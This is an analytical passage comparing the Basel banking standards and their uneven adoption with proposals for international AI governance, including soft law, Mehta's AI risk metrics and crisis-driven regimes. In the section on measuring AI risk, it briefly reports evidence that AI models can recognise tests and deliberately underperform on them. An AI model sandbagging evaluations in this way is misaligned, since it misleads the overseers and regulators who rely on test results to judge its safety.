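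In March 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed new rules (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new rules would reduce large banks' capital requirements by about 5%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). The proposal set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026), and in June banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026). On 1 December, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the Federal Reserve should vote on the final rules before the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

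The problem was that American regulators, who had a seat in the Basel negotiations, had agreed to more than they could get adopted at home, and their successors wanted something else. The case resembles actor mismatch, because the banks have no seat on the Committee and are powerful in Washington. But the 2023 plan went further than Basel requires in places, so the banks were partly resisting their own regulators' additions. Removing these additions brings the American rules closer to the standard in some respects, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, though they still differ on the output floor and market risk.

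Regulators and the industry also disagreed about how seriously to take the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, which had prompted regulators to propose tougher rules. Michael Hsu, then acting head of one of the three agencies, told GlobalMarkets that people had already forgotten the collapse and that memories of 2008 were fading. Tim Adams, head of the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, thought the bank's failure was an isolated case and that the risk of another financial crisis was "infinitesimally small". If Adams is right, there is much less reason to add further capital rules.

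Vague wording mattered much less. When a number in national law differs from the one in the Basel text, everyone can see the deviation and reviewers can estimate its effect, which is an advantage of precise soft law. This advantage has limits even in Basel, because the text lets banks use their own models, so two banks with similar loans can arrive at different risk weights.

The EU and the UK then delayed parts of their own rules so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage to American ones, which does not fit any of the three failure points. The EU has applied most of the final package since January 2025 but put off the market-risk rules until at least January 2027 (Liyanage, 2026). The UK published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from January 2027. It is phasing in the output floor until 2030 and has postponed the rules on banks' internal models for market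 risk until 2028, according to KPMG.

Seeing a large competitor hesitate was enough for the EU and the UK to delay, even without rejecting or misunderstanding the standard. Partners can also leave a flexible agreement, as Guzman and Meyer warned. Political support at the highest level did not prevent any of this. In late 2024, shortly after the American retreat, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors pledged to adopt the framework "in full, consistently and as soon as possible", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

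The delays have done limited damage so far. Fernando Restoy, who chaired the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, told GlobalMarkets that they were unwelcome but that the Committee had seen no fundamental departures from the standards. Tobias Adrian of the IMF worried that the delays might undermine international standard-setting.

### Why states comply, and whom the standards favour

No court can make a state adopt Basel standards, so the pressure has to come from elsewhere, including from investors and other banks. The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reports the credit rating agency's argument that full compliance would make European banks easier to compare and help restore investors' confidence in their risk-weighted assets. This pressure works best when investors can tell which rules a bank follows, but it did not stop the EU from keeping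 its deviations from the standards for years.

Peer review works through reputation within the Committee. Bruegel quotes a senior policymaker as saying that "compliance is influence", meaning that a jurisdiction that applies the agreed standards faithfully has more say over the next ones. The EU gained influence by promptly adopting Basel II, the 2004 accord, while the United States delayed, and then lost some of it with Basel III. The incentive is probably strongest for members that care about future negotiations and have little other leverage, whereas the United States has influence in Basel whatever its grade.

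The third source of pressure is access to large financial centres. In 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a capital standard, and other countries had to consider how staying out would affect their banks in New York and London. The Basel accord followed a year later. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American policymakers wanted the accord because it would shift some of the cost of tighter regulation onto foreign competitors, above all Japanese banks. On this reading, the first Basel standard spread because a powerful state gained from it, and the usual account of regulators solving a shared problem is at best incomplete.

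The same pressure affects countries that have no say in the rules. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Between a Soft and a Hard Place* (2025), the law professors Cristina Elena Popa Tache and Cătălin-Silviu Săraru describe Basel III as part of a "soft law regime with hard effects", since countries often write it into national law without much parliamentary debate. Their main example is the EU's own standards. They cite an IMF working paper's finding that regulators outside the EU often adopt these standards to avoid exclusion from international markets. They argue that such countries lose financial sovereignty through dependence, without being coerced, and call for consultation and review procedures that include the countries affected.

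This criticism also weakens Erdélyi and Goldsmith's claim that soft law partly protects weak states from pressure. A small country can legally ignore a Basel standard, but its banks may then find it harder to do business abroad. The United States can postpone the same standard for years, and other countries adjust. The Basel Committee has added members, but most of the countries that use its standards still don't belong to it.

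## Whether the banking model fits AI

Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite the Basel Committee as a success without comparing banking and AI as fields to regulate. Others, including a chair of the Committee, have taken the comparison further.

### Other proposals that draw on finance

In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, called the degree of international coordination on financial stability "really remarkable" and suggested that other fields could learn from it. According to *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024), he thought the problems of AI were impossible to solve without an international agreement. US regulators backed away from Basel III later that year.

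Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) is a volume of case studies, with a chapter by Christina Parajon Skinner on the BIS, the Basel Committee, the FSB and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The company concludes that the tasks AI governance has to perform matter more than which institution it should copy. It sees the FSB as a model for managing new risks to global stability, and looks to aviation and climate bodies for other tasks. Microsoft also wants domestic regulation and international governance to build on industry standards, whereas in banking regulators write the standards. Microsoft develops AI, so it has an interest in giving industry the larger role.

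*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed adaptation of Basel III and covers models that AI labs use internally. Mehta argues that AI rules address one model or lab at a time, much as bank regulators before 2008 examined single banks and missed risks building up across the sector. Under the proposal, labs would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to expert groups with prepared responses. Labs whose failure would harm the whole sector would face stricter requirements, as the largest banks do. Requirements would also tighten whenever capabilities advanced unusually fast.

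Mehta proposes that national agencies share a reporting format and recognise one another's work, without a global regulator. The system would start as a voluntary pilot and later become law. This is close to Erdélyi and Goldsmith's gradual approach, but Mehta borrows the content of Basel III, whereas they are interested in the Basel Committee's informality. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws instead on fields such as aviation and shipping, where treaties support technical standards.

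Financial bodies have also begun to address AI. In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, though it did not write them specifically for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems (RegTech Analyst, *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*). In August, the FSB's chair, Bailey (2026), warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that the risks of frontier models "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He also urged regulators to prioritize the safe release of advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

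The Financial Stability Board (FSB) could not simply become a stability board for AI. Its members supervise financial firms, but many of the companies that supply those firms with AI are beyond any financial regulator's reach, as the law professor Paech points out in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*.

### How alike the members are

Erdélyi and Goldsmith associate close control of information with "a more homogeneous group", but they expect a "very heterogeneous circle of members" for AI. The Basel Committee's members are also politically diverse, including authorities from the United States and China, but they are all central banks or bank supervisors and do similar work at home.

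The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a more mixed membership, which also includes international financial institutions and groups of regulators, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Still, all its members deal with finance, and it consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups without making them members.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith want governments, companies and researchers to take part in every aspect of AI policy design, including the first talks about the new body, because they see this as the only way to get enough expertise. But governments and companies are unlikely to share sensitive information in front of their rivals. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues note that developers have commercial reasons to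 withhold information about what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. They also think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models.

This difference weakens the case for the IAIO, because such a mixed membership does not suit an informal body that keeps information confidential. The objection does not apply to a smaller informal group of government institutes that test AI models, which would be much more like the Basel Committee. But that group would be less inclusive, and countries outside it might have to accept standards they had no part in writing.

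### Whether national supervisors exist

Basel standards bind banks only because national and EU authorities turn them into law and enforce them. AI has fewer such authorities, and they are newer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, and it sets penalties for violations. But in May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the toughest obligations on high-risk systems, some until 2028, according to Paech. China also has binding rules on generative AI, although the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that their main purpose is to control information.

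In the United States, Mehta would give the coordinating role to two federal bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither has a mandate to demand reports of AI incidents. Some states have their own AI laws, but Paech notes that the federal government is moving to pre-empt them.

Regulators also lack resources. Most agencies cannot test frontier models independently and have to rely on what developers tell them or let them see. Wilkinson and her co-authors note that Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute in 2023, whereas an industry estimate puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone. This gap is less telling than the inability to test models, because data centres cost far more than inspectors and the two figures are not directly comparable.

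The lack of supervisors makes an AI body less likely to work as well as Basel, but it may strengthen the case for having one. The IAIO is meant to help national policymakers, and governments that are still setting up their regulators need this help most. Until those regulators have legal powers, though, countries could formally adopt the IAIO's standards and change little in practice.

### Whether countries want the same thing

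Paech supports learning from finance, but he thinks digital regulation is harder to coordinate. After 2008, financial supervisors could agree on stability as their goal. Digital regulation has "no such common star", because countries make conflicting political choices about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and harmonising technical rules will not resolve those conflicts. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) is more pessimistic, finding no consensus on AI and "even less willingness to act in a coordinated manner".

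Paech's contrast is sound but overstates a little how much bank regulators agree. They also disagree about how much lending and growth to give up for stability, and the United States wanted the first Basel accord partly to raise costs for foreign competitors. Still, they were negotiating about a fairly narrow subject, and the Basel Committee never had to decide what people may say online or which weapons an army may use.

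Disagreement is one of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's main reasons for starting with soft law, so it does not weaken the case for informality, but it does weaken the case for one body that covers all of AI. Microsoft would focus international risk management on severe dangers where there is already broad agreement on the need to act, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons. Paech similarly recommends binding cooperation where countries' interests align and accepting differences elsewhere.

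### Whether regulators can measure AI risk

A bank's capital ratio is imperfect, but regulators can compare the risk weights used to calculate it with long records of loan losses. AI has no equivalent ratio, so Mehta proposes three measures.

The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions. It multiplies the computing power used to train the model (C) by its autonomy (A) and its reach (R), meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. A model with C = 100, A = 0.5 and R = 0.2 would score 10. If its developer connected it to many more systems and R rose to 0.8, the score would be 40 and the developer would have to take stronger precautions. A completely isolated model would score zero however capable it was, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for very capable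 models.

Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models of the time. If a competitor released a model twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy value, A, would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and its score from 40 to 20, although it would be just as dangerous. Mehta considers this moving scale an advantage because it keeps pace with the sector. It seems a serious flaw in a safety standard, however, since requirements could loosen as the technology became more dangerous, unless other parts of the system offset the effect.

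Mehta's second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with access only to its inputs and outputs. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders.

The third measure is how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, for example by refusing harmful requests. The comparison with banking is weakest here. Mehta cites evidence that models can recognise some tests and deliberately underperform on them. Bankers also manipulate risk models, but the loans themselves do not respond to inspection.

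Mehta replies that risk-weighted assets are also estimates and have still been useful. That is true, but regulators needed decades and several revisions to make them so. A binding limit on something nobody can measure would be worse than a voluntary one, so the difficulty of measuring AI risk doesn't weaken the case for soft law. But it makes an AI body less likely to match Basel, where reviewers can spot a country's deviation by comparing two numbers. Early AI standards would probably have to specify procedures, such as outside testing and incident reports, which would make them more like the Committee's core principles for supervisors than its capital ratio.

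### What non-compliance costs

Countries that depart from Basel standards can damage their reputation and lose investors' trust and market access, but these risks have not been enough to keep the United States to Basel III. Central Banking's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman rejected "blind adherence" to global standards.

Governments risk less by ignoring international standards for AI than for banking, and they have a stronger motive to do so. Companies can move to the most lenient jurisdiction, as the philosopher Floridi points out in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. The EU can make access to its market conditional on following its rules, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that other countries have not followed its lead on AI as many expected. They also describe how the United States and China hope that superintelligence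 would give them an advantage no rival could match. Cutting bank capital requirements may win a country's banks some business, whereas a government that ignores AI safety standards may believe that its national security is at stake.

This difference weakens the case for an informal body the most, at least for dangerous capabilities. Erdélyi and Goldsmith themselves think that strong incentives to cheat will eventually call for outside enforcement. The objection is much weaker for technical standards that companies want anyway because they make it easier to sell one product in several countries. States could also make soft law harder to ignore. Paech suggests making market access conditional, so that host countries keep some leverage over foreign firms. Host countries could do this without a treaty.

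### Several institutions instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions to govern AI, with none in charge of the others. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex. In the Endowment's view, no single body can build scientific understanding, set standards, spread the benefits of AI and protect international security all at once. With several bodies, membership can vary by subject, and states can make progress without treaties. The Endowment also acknowledges that there may be gaps and duplicated work, and that countries that dislike one institution can turn to another or set up a rival.

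This partly overlaps with Erdélyi and Goldsmith's view. They too expect progress to begin with non-binding agreements, and by 2020 they wanted to divide the work among existing organisations, though still with a single agency in the lead. Banks, insurers and securities markets have separate international standard setters, which supports the Carnegie Endowment on this point. But the FSB coordinates these bodies and the G20 gives them political direction, and AI has nothing comparable.

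Of the organisations that Erdélyi and Goldsmith considered as hosts in 2020, the OECD has done best. According to Floridi, lawmakers referred to its AI principles when preparing the EU's AI Act, and member countries review one another's progress on them. The G7 also asked the OECD to help monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, much as it once relied on the Basel Committee for principles of bank supervision. In July 2024, the OECD and the GPAI combined their AI work in a partnership under the GPAI's name. The partnership includes India but not China, so it partly meets Erdélyi and Goldsmith's condition that the OECD represent more than its own members.

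UNESCO reached far more countries, with all 193 of its member states adopting its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The United States was not a member then. It later rejoined but had still not adopted the recommendation by early 2024. Floridi criticises the text for assigning no specific responsibilities and setting up no monitoring. None of the agreements he considers most prominent came from the Dubai roundtable. So no candidate has become the leading agency that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had in mind, though the OECD has come closest.

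### What AI soft law has achieved so far

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Soft Law in International AI Governance*, see soft law as a way to shape AI while governments are too slow to agree on enforceable rules. Floridi worries that soft law is replacing such rules. He cites Erdélyi and Goldsmith's 2022 article as an example of the familiar story that law lags behind technology. He grants that the story has some truth but thinks it hides an equally serious problem, the excess of empty declarations. Each new one makes the next less credible and gives the public a false impression that somebody is in control.

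This is a criticism of how Erdélyi and Goldsmith frame the problem, and Floridi does not discuss their use of finance. The two had made a similar observation in 2020, when they wrote that very little of the energy in AI policy groups was leading to concrete action and that participants in some of them were losing enthusiasm.

Floridi distinguishes soft law that prepares the way for binding rules from soft law that replaces them. He looks for four features:

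- an expiry date or a review;
- a timetable for a binding agreement;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors;
- some monitoring or reporting.

He finds that the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi almost entirely lack them. Basel standards have most of them, including deadlines, peer reviews and members responsible for adoption, but no plan for a treaty. This suggests that soft law can work between states without becoming a treaty, provided that states turn it into binding national rules and someone checks that they do. Erdélyi and Goldsmith set no timetable for the IAIO and leave strong oversight for later.

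Floridi's evidence that repeated declarations lose credibility comes mostly from research on disaster warnings and from the technology industry's failed attempts to regulate itself. He does not measure whether governments take each new AI declaration less seriously, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 is a more recent test. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. By Floridi's criteria, the promise to share alerts makes it slightly better than most summit declarations.

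The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected soft law to attract states because it requires them to give up little sovereignty, but even a text this weak did not attract the two leading AI powers. The Basel Committee also started small, but its first members included the United States and other countries with the most important international banks. So far, AI soft law has rarely had both wide support and substance. Earlier in 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi declaration, but it contains no monitoring.

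Later in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year might be enough to agree on a non-binding text, but independent oversight will be harder, especially if it involves the kind of delegation that Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect states to resist.

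### Whether a crisis has to come first

Wilkinson and her co-authors doubt that better summits or clearer principles can overcome these obstacles. They argue that lasting international regimes seldom come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster, when the harm from doing nothing becomes too great. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to the FSB in its present form and to Basel III, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to agreements on nuclear safety.

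The Basel Committee's origin in the bank failures of 1974 supports Wilkinson and colleagues' view that a crisis can make agreement possible. The 1988 accord is a partial exception, because American and British pressure seems to have mattered at least as much as any single crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues concentrate on three crises that prompted a response, including COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. These cases can show how a crisis makes agreement possible, but not how often crises pass without an agreement.

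If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's hope that states will coordinate before serious harm occurs is too optimistic. But Wilkinson and colleagues also find that crisis responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. In 2009, the G20 could build on the Financial Stability Forum and ask an experienced Basel Committee for new standards. Preparing for a crisis is arguably a better reason to set up an informal AI body now than the hope that it will gradually become a regulator, because the body would be useful even if states refused to give it more power until something went wrong.

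To be useful in a crisis, it would have to do more than hold discussions. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing draft treaties with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, procedures for shutting models down, and direct lines of communication between governments. They also warn that the opportunity passes as attention shifts, as it did in American banking within two years of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. Waiting for a crisis is a much worse plan for AI than for banking if the first AI disaster could be too large to recover from.
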